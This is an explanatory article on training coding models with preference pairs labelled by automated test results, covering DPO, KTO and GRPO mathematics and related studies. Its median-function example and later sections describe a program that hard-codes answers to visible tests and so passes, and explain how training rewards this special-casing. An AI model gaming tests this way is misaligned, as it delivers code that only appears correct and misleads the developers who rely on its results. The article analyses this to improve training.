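# How preference pairs built from automated test outcomes shape what coding models learn

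## What is a preference pair built from test results?

A preference pair is a unit of training data for language models that consists of two answers to the same request, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers use these pairs late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus (pretraining) and then to imitate good answers to example requests (supervised fine-tuning). In preference training, the model learns to make the chosen answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one.

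For chat assistants, the labels usually come from people or from a second language model that compares the answers. Code can also be labelled by running it. If one program passes a set of automated tests and another program for the same task fails, the test results alone are enough to rank the two. This costs far less than human judgement, and developers can produce pairs by the thousand. However, the model learns from any program that passes the tests, and that program may not be a correct solution.

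### From a task to a pair

Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the procedure in close to its plainest form:

1. The developers collect programming tasks, each with a test suite, meaning the set of automated tests that will grade the attempts. Miao and colleagues gathered theirs from the web, including the competition sites LeetCode and Codeforces.
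2. The model attempts every task several times. One complete attempt is a rollout. The model picks each next piece of text partly at random, so rollouts for the same task differ. Here there were eight per task.
3. A sandbox, an isolated environment in which faulty code can do no damage, runs each rollout on the test inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones.
4. A rollout that passes every test gets the label "chosen", and any other rollout the label "rejected". This is all-or-nothing grading.
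5. For each task the developers draw one chosen and one rejected rollout at random. A task on which all eight attempts passed, or all eight failed, yields nothing. The whole collection came to roughly 3,000 pairs.
6. The model trains on the pairs.

The rollouts normally come from the model that the developers are about to train, which makes the data on-policy. Using another model's rollouts seems to work less well. Miao and colleagues tried both with DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, an open coding model. Preference training on pairs from its own rollouts raised its score on MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, from 74.3% to 76.5%, while training on pairs from a different model, CodeQwen1.5 7B, lowered it to 73.5%. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems, the model solved three more problems after training on its own pairs and one more after training on CodeQwen's.

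### A worked example: the median of a list

Suppose a model is asked to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value after sorting or, for a list of even length, the mean of the two middle values. The suite has five tests, all visible in the prompt. Test t1 uses [1,2,3], t2 uses [5], t3 uses [1,2,3,4], t4 uses [1,1,10], and t5 uses a long list of odd length. The model produces six rollouts.

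| Rollout | What the program does | Failed tests | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Computes the median correctly | none | 5/5 |
| B | Recognises the five test inputs and returns a stored answer for each | none | 5/5 |
| C | Sorts the list and takes the middle element, whatever the length | t3 | 4/5 |
| D | Returns the mean, which equals the median in t1 to t3 | t4, t5 | 3/5 |
| E | Does not run | all | 0/5 |
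| F | Computes the median correctly, but timed out once on t5 | t5 | 4/5 |

Under all-or-nothing grading, A and B pass and C, D, E and F fail, which gives 2 × 4 = 8 possible pairs. Three of them, A over C, A over D and A over E, are sound. The pair A over F compares two correct programs, so the model can learn only incidental differences between them. The remaining four, B over C, D, E and F, all reward stored answers, and B over F also ranks a useless program above a correct one. If the developers draw one pair at random from this task, as in step 5, the chance that it is sound is three in eight.

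The eight comparisons do not include the most instructive one, A over B. That pair would teach the model to compute the median rather than special-case, which means writing code that recognises the test inputs without solving the general task. But both programs pass all five tests, so the results do not rank one above the other.

Few real tasks would produce all of these programs in six attempts, but each kind of error does occur, and the labels do not show which pairs it affects.

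### Why passing is evidence and not proof

Rollout B is a false pass, a wrong program that passes the whole suite. Rollout F is a false fail, a correct program that the suite marks as failing. *DSTC* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides notation for the difference between passing the available tests and being correct. Let *r*(*z*, *y*) be 1 if program *y* passes test *z* and 0 if it fails. For each task, the paper distinguishes a hypothetical ideal test *z*\*, which checks every program perfectly, from the test *z* that developers actually have, which may be incomplete or wrong. Training aims to produce a model whose programs satisfy *r*(*z*\*, *y*) = 1, but the training data record only *r*(*z*, *y*). In a false pass, *r*(*z*, *y*) = 1 and *r*(*z*\*, *y*) = 0; in a false fail, *r*(*z*, *y*) = 0 and *r*(*z*\*, *y*) = 1.

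The gap exists even when every test is correct, because a suite only samples a program's behaviour. A function on lists accepts infinitely many inputs, and five tests check only five of them. If a program is wrong on a share *e* of all inputs, it passes *n* randomly chosen tests with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. A program that is wrong on a tenth of inputs passes five tests 59% of the time and fifty tests about 0.5% of the time. Adding tests therefore quickly lowers the chance that a program with accidental mistakes passes. It does not help in the same way against B, because the calculation assumes that a program's errors are independent of the choice of tests, and B is wrong everywhere except on the tests. As long as the prompt displays the suite, B can store the answer to each added test.

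Benchmarks give some idea of how often wrong programs pass ordinary test suites. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval but has dozens of times more tests. Miao and colleagues report that CodeQwen1.5 7B, before any preference training, scored 82.9% on the original tests and 77.4% on the extended ones. Those scores correspond to 136 and 127 problems solved, so about nine of the 136 programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

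Training data show a similar pattern. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models write programs made of several functions, then tested each function separately as well as the whole program. The 6,573 training examples for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B contained 1,428 conflicts in which the full program passed its suite but one of its functions failed its own tests. The 11,397 examples for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters contained 1,194. Not every conflict is a false pass, because the program may never call the faulty function on the inputs where it goes wrong, or the function's tests, which another language model wrote, may be too strict. Still, the counts are high enough that passing the suite should not be taken as proof that a program is correct.

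False fails have more ordinary causes, such as a time limit on a busy machine, an expected answer that is itself wrong, or a check that accepts only one output format. Sometimes the developers' own rules produce them. In *Code-Optimise*, Gee, Gritta and colleagues (2024) wanted programs that were fast as well as correct, so they ran each one in blocks of 50 and repeated the block until the running times agreed closely. If the times never settled, they labelled the program "failed" regardless of its output. They expected this to be rare, but such a label describes the measurement rather than the program, as it does for rollout F.

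### Three ways to train on the results

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the usual loss for pairs, a loss being the number that training tries to lower. For a single pair, the loss that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define comes to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad \text{where } h(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

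Training lowers the average of this quantity over all the pairs. Here *x* is the task, *y_w* the chosen rollout and *y_l* the rejected one. The log-ratio *h*(*y*) measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of rollout *y*. The model in training, with parameters θ, gives *y* the probability π_θ(*y* | *x*), and the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training, gives it π_ref(*y* | *x*). The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A larger value of the positive constant β holds the model closer to the reference.

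For the pair A over C, the two models are identical at the start of training, so *h* is 0 for both rollouts and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of A by 2 and lowers that of C by 3, the expression inside σ becomes 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47. The formula does not include the number of tests a rollout passed, so C, with four passes, and E, with none, both count simply as rejected.

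The loss is derived from an older reinforcement learning problem, which is to maximise a reward *r*(*x*, *y*) minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution, in which the best model's probability for a rollout is proportional to π_ref(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β). Solving this for the reward gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the task. They then assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one rollout is preferred to another is σ of the difference between their rewards. The task term cancels from this difference only if both rollouts attempt the same task, so every pair must be built that way. With the term gone, no separate reward model is needed.

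Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), introduced in *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), trains on single rollouts labeled good or bad instead of on pairs. Training raises the value λ_D σ(β(*h* − *z*₀)) for a good rollout and λ_U σ(β(*z*₀ − *h*)) for a bad one, where *h* is the same log-ratio as in the DPO loss and *z*₀ is a reference point that estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from its frozen copy. The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad rollouts. *KTO* gives a rule of thumb by which the median task, with two passes and four fails, would need a λ_D two to three times λ_U. KTO would use all six rollouts, with four labeled correctly and two (B and F) labeled incorrectly. In the paper's experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. Those experiments used general conversation data without test results, and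 KTO scored only slightly higher than DPO on the one coding benchmark, HumanEval (30.9% against 30.1%).

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method, for mathematics. The model produces a group of rollouts for one task, and each rollout receives a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes rollouts with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable. If the reward is 1 for passing the whole suite and 0 otherwise, A and B each score about +1.41 in the median task, and C, D, E and F each score about −0.71. This separates the rollouts into the same two groups as the all-or-nothing pairs. However, DPO in its standard form trains on a fixed set of pairs, while GRPO samples fresh rollouts from the model as it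 changes.

### Pairs beside reinforcement learning

Several groups built preference pairs from test results in 2024. Gee and colleagues sampled 100 programs per task and paired passing programs with failing ones, and fast programs with slow ones. *PLUM* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2024) used tests written by GPT-4. *CodeDPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) used generated programs and generated tests to score each other. DSTC used only programs and tests generated by the model being trained.

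Gee and colleagues chose DPO to avoid the complexity and instability of reinforcement learning. DPO also appealed because it needed less computing time. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, compared it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older reinforcement-learning method from which GRPO descends. DPO took about 4 hours on one machine, while PPO took about 28 hours on two and had a slightly lower average score. That comparison used a learned model of answer quality as the reward. For tasks with checkable answers, the Tulu 3 developers kept PPO.

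Miao and colleagues also argued that models can learn more from coarse labels when the labels are used to form preference pairs. A typical reward rule gives every program that fails a test the same −0.3, however close it came to passing, whereas a model trained with DPO assigns different implied rewards to two failing programs. Their own example weakens this argument. The task is to return 0 if the digits of the smallest number in a list have an odd sum, and 1 otherwise. One failing program swaps the two outputs, so it is wrong on every input. The other checks whether the number itself is odd, and is right on some inputs. DPO's implied reward is higher for the first program, which may be closer to a correct program as text, since one change would repair it, but behaves worse than the second.

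DPO still improved CodeQwen1.5 7B in that study, raising its HumanEval score from 82.9% to 87.8%. Training the same starting model only to imitate the chosen programs lowered its score to 79.3%, so the rejected programs contributed to DPO's gain.

*Seed-Coder* (2025), a report on a family of 8-billion-parameter coding models, describes using both approaches. For the instruction-following model, the developers sampled hundreds of candidate answers per prompt, ran them against unit tests in a sandbox, and trained with DPO on about 20,000 pairs from hard examples. They trained the reasoning model with GRPO on competition problems.

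*Olmo 3* (2025), on an open family of general models, found that DPO followed by reinforcement learning gave better results than reinforcement learning straight after supervised fine-tuning. This supports using DPO as a preparatory stage, but it is little evidence about test-based pairs, because the Olmo pairs were not built from test results. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of the pairs simply ranked a large model's answer above a much smaller model's, and a GPT model judged another 125,000.

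Reports from 2026 mostly use test results for reinforcement learning. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes unit tests as a reliable and scalable signal for this training and extends the approach from competition problems to a broader range of programming tasks. *CodeMidas* (2026) applies GRPO with machine-written tests and keeps only tasks that have both successful and failed attempts, which is also what a preference pair requires. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.7 Code improves through reinforcement learning alone on 1,700 tasks with hidden tests or other hidden checks. DPO has shifted toward work that tests cannot grade. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) uses it for writing, instruction following and safety, and finds that it helps most where one can tell a better answer from a worse one but cannot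 list what makes an answer right. Researchers working on smaller models, such as Nechnech and colleagues, still use test-based pairs.

Much of the recent evidence about learning from tests therefore comes from reinforcement learning and only partly applies to pairs. A false pass affects both methods, because each gives B the same credit as A. But a fixed set of pairs can contain only tricks the model produced when developers sampled it. Reinforcement learning keeps sampling, so it also rewards tricks that first appear during training. Pairs come closer to this when developers rebuild them from the updated model during training, as Zhang and colleagues did in the online version of PLUM.

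## What does a model learn from a single pair?

Training on a pair moves the model's parameters in small steps against the gradient of the loss, which is the direction that raises the loss fastest. The DPO gradient is short enough to read term by term, and doing so shows what the model learns from a pair and what the pair doesn't determine.

### The gradient

Write *u* for β[*h*(*y_w*) − *h*(*y_l*)], so that the loss for one pair is −log σ(*u*). The derivative of −log σ(*u*) with respect to *u* is −σ(−*u*). The reference model is frozen, so it contributes nothing to the gradient of *h*, and the chain rule gives

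$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The bracket sets the direction. A step against the gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen rollout and lowers that of the rejected rollout, with equal weight on each. The factor σ(−*u*) scales the step. It is 0.5 at the start of training, approaches 1 if the model comes to rank the pair in the wrong order, and approaches 0 as the model learns the right order.

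The weight approaches 0 slowly. With β at 0.1, it is still 0.38 after training has widened the log-probability gap between A (the correct median program) and C (the one that fails on even-length lists) by 5. It drops to 0.05 only when the gap has widened by about 30, which means the ratio of A's probability to C's has grown by a factor of roughly ten trillion. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds that each gradient in the bracket equals the gradient of the rollout's probability, divided by that probability, which strengthens the update for rollouts that are already improbable. DPO can therefore keep lowering the probability of a program that the model is already very unlikely to write.

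The appendix to the original paper by Rafailov and colleagues gives this derivation with the two rollouts inside σ in reverse order. With that sign, the push would grow as the model learned the pair. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026), which applies the method to models that take images as input, derives the weight with the correct sign.

### Where the two programs part

A language model writes a program one token at a time, a token being a word, a symbol or a fragment of one. The log-probability of the whole program is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the task and on everything written so far:

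$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_{k} \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Suppose that program A, which is correct, reads

```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    n = len(s)
    m = n // 2
    if n % 2 == 1:
        return s[m]
    return (s[m - 1] + s[m]) / 2
```

and that program C, which takes the middle element whatever the length, reads

```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
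    n = len(s)
    m = n // 2
    return s[m]
```

The first four lines are the same in both programs. Each token in them follows the same task and the same preceding text, so the model gives it the same log-probability and the same gradient in both. DPO subtracts one program's terms from the other's, so the terms for these tokens cancel. As a result, this pair does not directly teach the model to sort the list or to avoid sorting it.

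The programs diverge at the start of the fifth line, where A continues with `if` and C with `return`. Both continuations are in the same probability distribution, and training on the pair raises the probability of `if` relative to `return`. This is the useful lesson, because a program that checks for odd and even lengths has to depart from C near this point.

From that point on, the gradients no longer cancel exactly. Both programs contain `return s[m]`, but in A the line follows a check for odd length and in C it does not. Because the preceding text differs, the model's probabilities for these tokens differ, and so do the gradients. DPO makes `s[m]` more probable in the first context and less probable in the second. If the model represents the two contexts similarly, these updates partly offset each other. Neither update has much to do with the bug, which was the missing check. The loss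 applies the same factor to every token of a rollout, and a test result does not identify which token was at fault. Some later losses concentrate the update on the faulty tokens.

### Why the chosen program can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. In the earlier worked example, A gained 2 in log-probability, C lost 3 and the loss fell to 0.47. If training instead lowers A's log-probability by 1 and C's by 6, the gap is still 5 and the loss is still 0.47, but the model writes A about a third as often as before.

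The lost probability has to go to other programs. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three possible answers that start at probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. In the only training pair, the first answer is preferred to the second. A model that ends at 0.2, 0 and 0.8 has reduced the loss to zero, although the preferred answer has become less likely and the third answer, which isn't in the pair, has become more likely.

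The loss permits this outcome but does not require it. To see why training often produces it, consider how a model chooses a token. It holds an internal state, a list of numbers, and scores each candidate by the inner product of that state with a vector belonging to the candidate. The scores then become probabilities. Suppose that the chosen token has the vector (3, 1), the rejected token (3, 0) and a third token (0, 2). DPO moves the internal state along the difference between the first two vectors, which is (0, 1). One such step adds 1 to the score of the chosen token, 0 to that of the rejected token and 2 to that of the third. If the three began at probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, they end at about 0.36, 0.05 and 0.59. The chosen token has gained on the rejected one and still become less probable. (Real training also changes the vectors, which this example holds fixed.)

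The trouble in the example arises because the chosen and rejected vectors differ only in a small component, and a third token may have more of it. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this and calls the effect likelihood displacement. The effect is benign when the probability goes to answers as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones. The paper's simplest experiments used one prompt with one-token answers. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, and the lost probability went mostly to variants such as "yes". When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and forms of "Yes" gained.

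They found the same in a realistic setting, when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. Its refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so most of the rejected answers showed the behaviour that the training was meant to strengthen. Pairs built from all-or-nothing test results always set a pass against a fail, but a false fail can still result in a pair where both programs are correct. In A over F, for example, both median programs are correct but F timed out, so the pair has the same structure as a refusal preferred to a refusal.

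How similar must two programs be before this becomes a risk? *Smaug* (2024), which proved that DPO can lower the chosen answer's probability and proposed a modified loss, DPO-Positive, to prevent it, found the effect especially in datasets whose pairs have a low edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one text into the other. Many test-based pairs look like this, A over C among them. Razin and colleagues tested edit distance directly and found that it did not predict which pairs caused the fall. A measure based on the model's internal states did:

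$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

Here *H_w* and *H_l* are the sums of the internal states over the chosen and the rejected answer. Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 pairs drawn from different levels of this score. The chosen answers lost more probability as the score rose, and gained probability when the pairs had the lowest scores. The data was conversational, so we don't yet know whether the score works as well on programs. The result does suggest that developers cannot tell from the text of A and C alone whether the pair is harmful.

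The effect of a pair also depends on the other pairs in the dataset. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took a single training step on one isolated pair, and the chosen answer became more probable and the rejected one less, as intended. When they took a step on a whole dataset, many chosen answers became less probable, because an update meant for one answer also affects related ones. Razin and colleagues did find that the chosen answer became less probable when they trained on a single prompt, but they used a full training run and closely related answers. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also measured a fall in probability on held-out test data, for both chosen and rejected answers.

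For code, the most direct evidence comes from Yin and colleagues. They trained three coding models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 2,500 pairs and tracked the log-probabilities for 500 of those pairs every 100 updates. On the code-correctness pairs, DPO lowered the probability of the chosen programs, the rejected programs and variants resembling either, and it lowered the probability of the rejected programs most. The probability of the chosen programs also fell when the models had supervised fine-tuning before DPO.

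A fall in the chosen program's probability need not make the model worse at programming. There are many correct ways to write a median function, so the lost probability may go to another of them, and a benchmark accepts any correct program. The loss function that Miao and colleagues used has no term to keep the chosen program's probability from falling, yet DPO improved all three of their models, including CodeLlama-Instruct 7B, which went from 39.0% to 42.7% on HumanEval. The fall is best understood as a loss of control, because the pair determines which program the model moves away from, but the model's internal geometry largely determines which programs become more likely instead.

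### The added supervised term

The usual remedy is to add a second loss that rewards the chosen program for its own probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

The constant α sets the weight of the supervised term. The push on the chosen program becomes βσ(−*u*) + α, while the push on the rejected one remains βσ(−*u*). As the model learns the pair, βσ(−*u*) fades but α does not. Zhang and colleagues trained all their *CodeDPO* models with a loss of this form, for stability.

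Unlike the rest of the loss, the supervised term makes every token of the preferred program more probable. In the pair A over C, the first four lines therefore no longer cancel, and the instruction to sort also becomes more probable, which is desirable. In the pair B over C, where B is the program that stores the answers to the five tests, the same term trains the model to reproduce those stored answers. Adding the supervised term makes training more stable, but it also makes it more harmful when a wrong program passes the tests.

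The supervised term is popular, but its measured benefit is less clear. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that adding the term prevented the drop, but refusal rates rose more when they left the loss alone and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores. In *CodeDPO*, DeepSeekCoder-1.3B's HumanEval score rose from 31.5% to 42.1% after DPO with the supervised term, to 40.9% after KTO, and to 39.0% after supervised fine-tuning on the best programs. The comparison did not include DPO without the term, so it does not show how much the term contributed.

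Yin and colleagues go further, arguing that where tests can establish correctness, supervised training is enough and DPO adds little or does harm. Their method combines the two losses and gives DPO more weight as the model becomes more confident in the chosen program. But DPO beat imitation of the chosen programs in studies by Miao and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, which counts against the claim that supervised training is enough. Zhang and colleagues also observed that as the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2 learned to imitate correct programs, incorrect ones became more probable too, which could cause imitation to stall. A near-miss such as C shares most of its text with A, and the model needs a rejected example to learn to tell them apart.

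### Order without distance

The DPO loss does not include the number of tests each program passed. The pair A over C therefore starts training with the same loss and the same weight of 0.5 as the pair A over E, even though E does not run. The updates from the two pairs differ only because C and E are different texts.

This spares developers from assigning a number to every kind of failure, which Miao and colleagues count as an advantage, but it also discards information. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) modifies the loss so that a pair with a clearer preference must reach a larger gap. In standard DPO, developers can express "C was nearly right" only through the pairs they form, for example by adding a pair that prefers C to E.

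### The same tests under reinforcement learning

GRPO turns the same test results into a different update. Suppose that *m* of *K* rollouts pass and *n* fail, with a reward of 1 or 0. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each pass a score of √(*n*/*m*) and each fail −√(*m*/*n*). *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) shows that the update for the group is then

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\,\big(\bar{s}^{+} - \bar{s}^{-}\big)$$

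where *s̄*⁺ is the average gradient of log-probability over the passing rollouts and *s̄*⁻ the average over the failing ones. The result assumes that GRPO's clipping, a limit on how far one update can move the model, is not active. A difference between two averages is also the average of all the pairwise differences, and each pairwise difference is the bracket from the DPO gradient. In the median task, with two passes and four fails, GRPO in effect trains on all eight possible pairs at once, each with a weight of about 0.06. The four pairs that reward stored answers are among them.

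A pair's weight in DPO shrinks as the model learns it, while in GRPO the weight depends on how many of the group's rollouts pass. The central point of *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* is that an even split between passes and failures produces the largest update and a unanimous group produces none. With eight rollouts per task, the factor √(*mn*)/*K* is 0.5 for a task with four passes and 0.33 for a task with one. A developer who draws one DPO pair from each task gives both the same weight at the start of training.

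The two methods can also treat shared text differently. Suppose that A and C begin with the same four lines and none of the other four rollouts does. DPO on the pair A over C gives those lines no training signal. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) writes out a common version of the GRPO loss in which every token carries its rollout's score. On the first update after sampling, the shared lines then receive the scores of both rollouts, 1.41 − 0.71 = 0.71, and become more probable, because the programs that sort first scored higher on average than the whole group. A single pair does not contain that information, but a set that also included pairs such as A over D, the program that returns the mean, would.

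In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran GRPO with only two rollouts per task, the fewest that allow a comparison. If one passes and the other fails, their scores are +1 and −1; if they tie, the model learns nothing from them. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks and models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, this version kept 98.1% of the performance of GRPO with sixteen rollouts, while using an eighth of the rollouts and about a fifth of the training time. For code, they report only that the reward rose in a similar way during training. They conclude that GRPO is in effect online DPO. The experiment supports part of this claim by showing that a contrast between one pass and one fail is enough to learn from. But both rollouts always came from the current model, so the experiment does not show that a fixed set of pairs would have done as well.

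### DPO against PPO on competition problems

DPO performed badly in the best-known direct comparison with PPO on code. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Code Llama models on APPS, a collection of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. PPO received a reward of 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. For DPO, they sampled five programs per problem from the model being trained, labelled them with the same tests, and formed pairs from them, a procedure they call iterative DPO. The table gives pass@5, the share of problems for which at least one of five sampled programs passes all tests, for the three difficulty levels in the order introductory / interview / competition.

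| Code Llama | Supervised only | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0 / 7.8 / 2.8% | 20.9 / 3.4 / 1.3% | 29.4 / 7.6 / 2.4% |
| 13B | 33.7 / 8.7 / 3.6% | 33.0 / 8.0 / 2.8% | 36.4 / 11.5 / 4.6% |
| 34B | 38.6 / 10.1 / 3.9% | 34.2 / 9.3 / 3.7% | 44.4 / 18.0 / 9.1% |

On CodeContests, a harder benchmark, each model generated 1,000 programs per problem, and ten that passed the public tests were submitted to the hidden ones. The supervised 34B model solved 15.2% of the test problems this way, PPO 22.4%, iterative DPO 3.2% and ordinary DPO none. After one pass through the data, the DPO model produced many meaningless code fragments.

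Xu and colleagues explain the failure with an argument similar to the three-answer example. PPO penalises drift from the reference model on whatever the model currently writes, so it penalises a strange new program as soon as one appears. DPO compares the model with its reference only on the rollouts in the pairs, so the probability of other programs can rise unchecked. The meaningless fragments are consistent with this explanation.

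The way the pairs were built probably contributed as well. The ordinary DPO run on CodeContests used correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, not from the model. On APPS, whenever none of the five rollouts passed, a correct solution from the dataset served as the chosen program. This must have happened often on hard problems. Such a pair compares the dataset's code with the model's own, so the model can lower the loss by learning differences of style. PPO also needed three refinements to work well, among them a much larger batch. Without them, PPO lowered the 34B model's score on introductory problems to 18.0%, less than half that of the supervised model.

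Later studies show that test-based pairs do not always cause the collapse. Miao and colleagues made pairs entirely from the model's own rollouts and improved every model they trained. Zhang and colleagues took their programs from a different model and added the supervised term. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition tasks, this raised DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B from 39.9% to 51.9% on easy problems and from 7.4% to 12.2% on medium ones, but only from 0.4% to 0.7% on hard ones. Neither study ran reinforcement learning on the same tasks and tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their results are comparable to those of online methods, but acknowledge that they made no thorough comparison with GRPO. DPO from test results can clearly improve a coding model, but whether it can match well-tuned reinforcement learning on hard problems is unsettled. The one direct comparison here favours reinforcement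 learning.

### When a reinforcement-learning result applies to pairs

Reinforcement learning and training on preference pairs both move the model towards rollouts that pass the tests and away from rollouts that fail, so both push it towards incorrect code that passes. A reinforcement-learning result carries over to pairs if it follows from which rollouts pass and which fail, and if those rollouts would also be in the pairs.

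Even then, only the direction of the effect carries over. Its size depends on the weights, which differ, and on how often the model meets the program again. The case is strongest when the reward was all-or-nothing and the pairs are on-policy and recent. Yao and colleagues, in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, find that even group-based reinforcement learning needs to restrain its updates and select its data deliberately once its samples are no longer fresh. A fixed set of pairs is no longer fresh from the first update onwards.

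A result that depends on sampling during training, such as special-casing that first appears after several hundred steps of GRPO, carries over to DPO only if developers keep rebuilding the pairs from the updated model. Findings about the size of a reward, such as how much to give a program that passes four of five tests, have to be restated as findings about which pairs to form, because DPO discards the size. A stable GRPO or PPO run is no evidence that DPO on the same tests will be stable, since the chosen program can lose probability while the DPO loss improves. Developers who train on pairs therefore need to track the log-probability of the chosen programs separately.

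## What can be done when every attempt passes or every attempt fails?

When the tests grade all of a task's rollouts the same, the task yields no preference pair for DPO. How many tasks are lost this way depends on the number of rollouts and on how hard each task is for the model.

### How often a task yields a pair

Suppose that each rollout passes the suite with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *k* rollouts then pass with probability *p*^*k* and all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of getting at least one of each is

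$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$$

The table gives this chance for 8, 20 and 100 rollouts per task, the numbers in *Aligning CodeLLMs*, *PLUM* and *Code-Optimise*.

| Success rate *p* | *k* = 8 | *k* = 20 | *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.63 |

Dropping ties therefore concentrates training on tasks of middling difficulty. For example, if the model's success rate is 0.01 on 400 tasks, 0.5 on 200 and 0.95 on another 400, eight rollouts per task will yield a preference pair for about 31, 198 and 135 tasks, respectively. The middling tasks make up a fifth of the pool but more than half of the tasks that yield pairs.

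The share of tasks that yield pairs also changes as the model improves. A task whose success rate rises from 1% to 5% becomes four times as likely to yield a pair, while one that rises from 50% to 95% becomes two thirds less likely to. Gee and colleagues kept a problem only if at least two of its 100 rollouts passed and at least one failed, because they also wanted to compare the speed of two working programs. Of 384 training problems, 48% met this condition for the one-billion-parameter StarCoder and 68% for the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama. A problem with a 5% success rate would meet it 96% of the time, so the model must have almost always failed or almost always passed most of the excluded problems, and a few more rollouts would not have recovered them.

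### Discarding the task or sampling more

The simplest remedy is to discard these tasks. In *PLUM*, Zhang and colleagues dropped every task with no correct rollout, to keep the trained model close to the original and prevent it from forgetting what it could already do. Their concern is reasonable, because a task with only rejected programs can teach the model only what to avoid.

If tasks where every attempt fails are dropped, the model gets no training on the tasks it cannot yet do. Some ability may still carry over from easier tasks. After training with KTO on data filtered in this way, CodeQwen1.5 7B improved from 0.9% to 3.0% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench, but the weaker MagiCoder-S-CL solved none of them before or after.

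Developers can instead keep sampling a task until they have both a pass and a fail. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, derives the expected number of rollouts. If the first rollout passes, which happens with probability *p*, the first fail takes another 1/(1 − *p*) rollouts on average. If the first one fails, the first pass takes another 1/*p*. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities and counting the first rollout as well, the expected total comes to

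$$\mathbb{E}[N] = 1+\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{1-p}{p}$$

A task with a success rate of 50% needs 3 rollouts on average to produce both a pass and a fail, while one at 5% needs about 20 and one at 1% about 100. The compute needed to get a pair from one task at 1% would therefore cover about 33 tasks at 50%. Pairs from very hard tasks are also less varied, because a task with one pass and 99 fails has the same chosen program in every pair. That single pass is also more likely to be an incorrect program that the tests didn't catch.

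### The same problem in reinforcement learning

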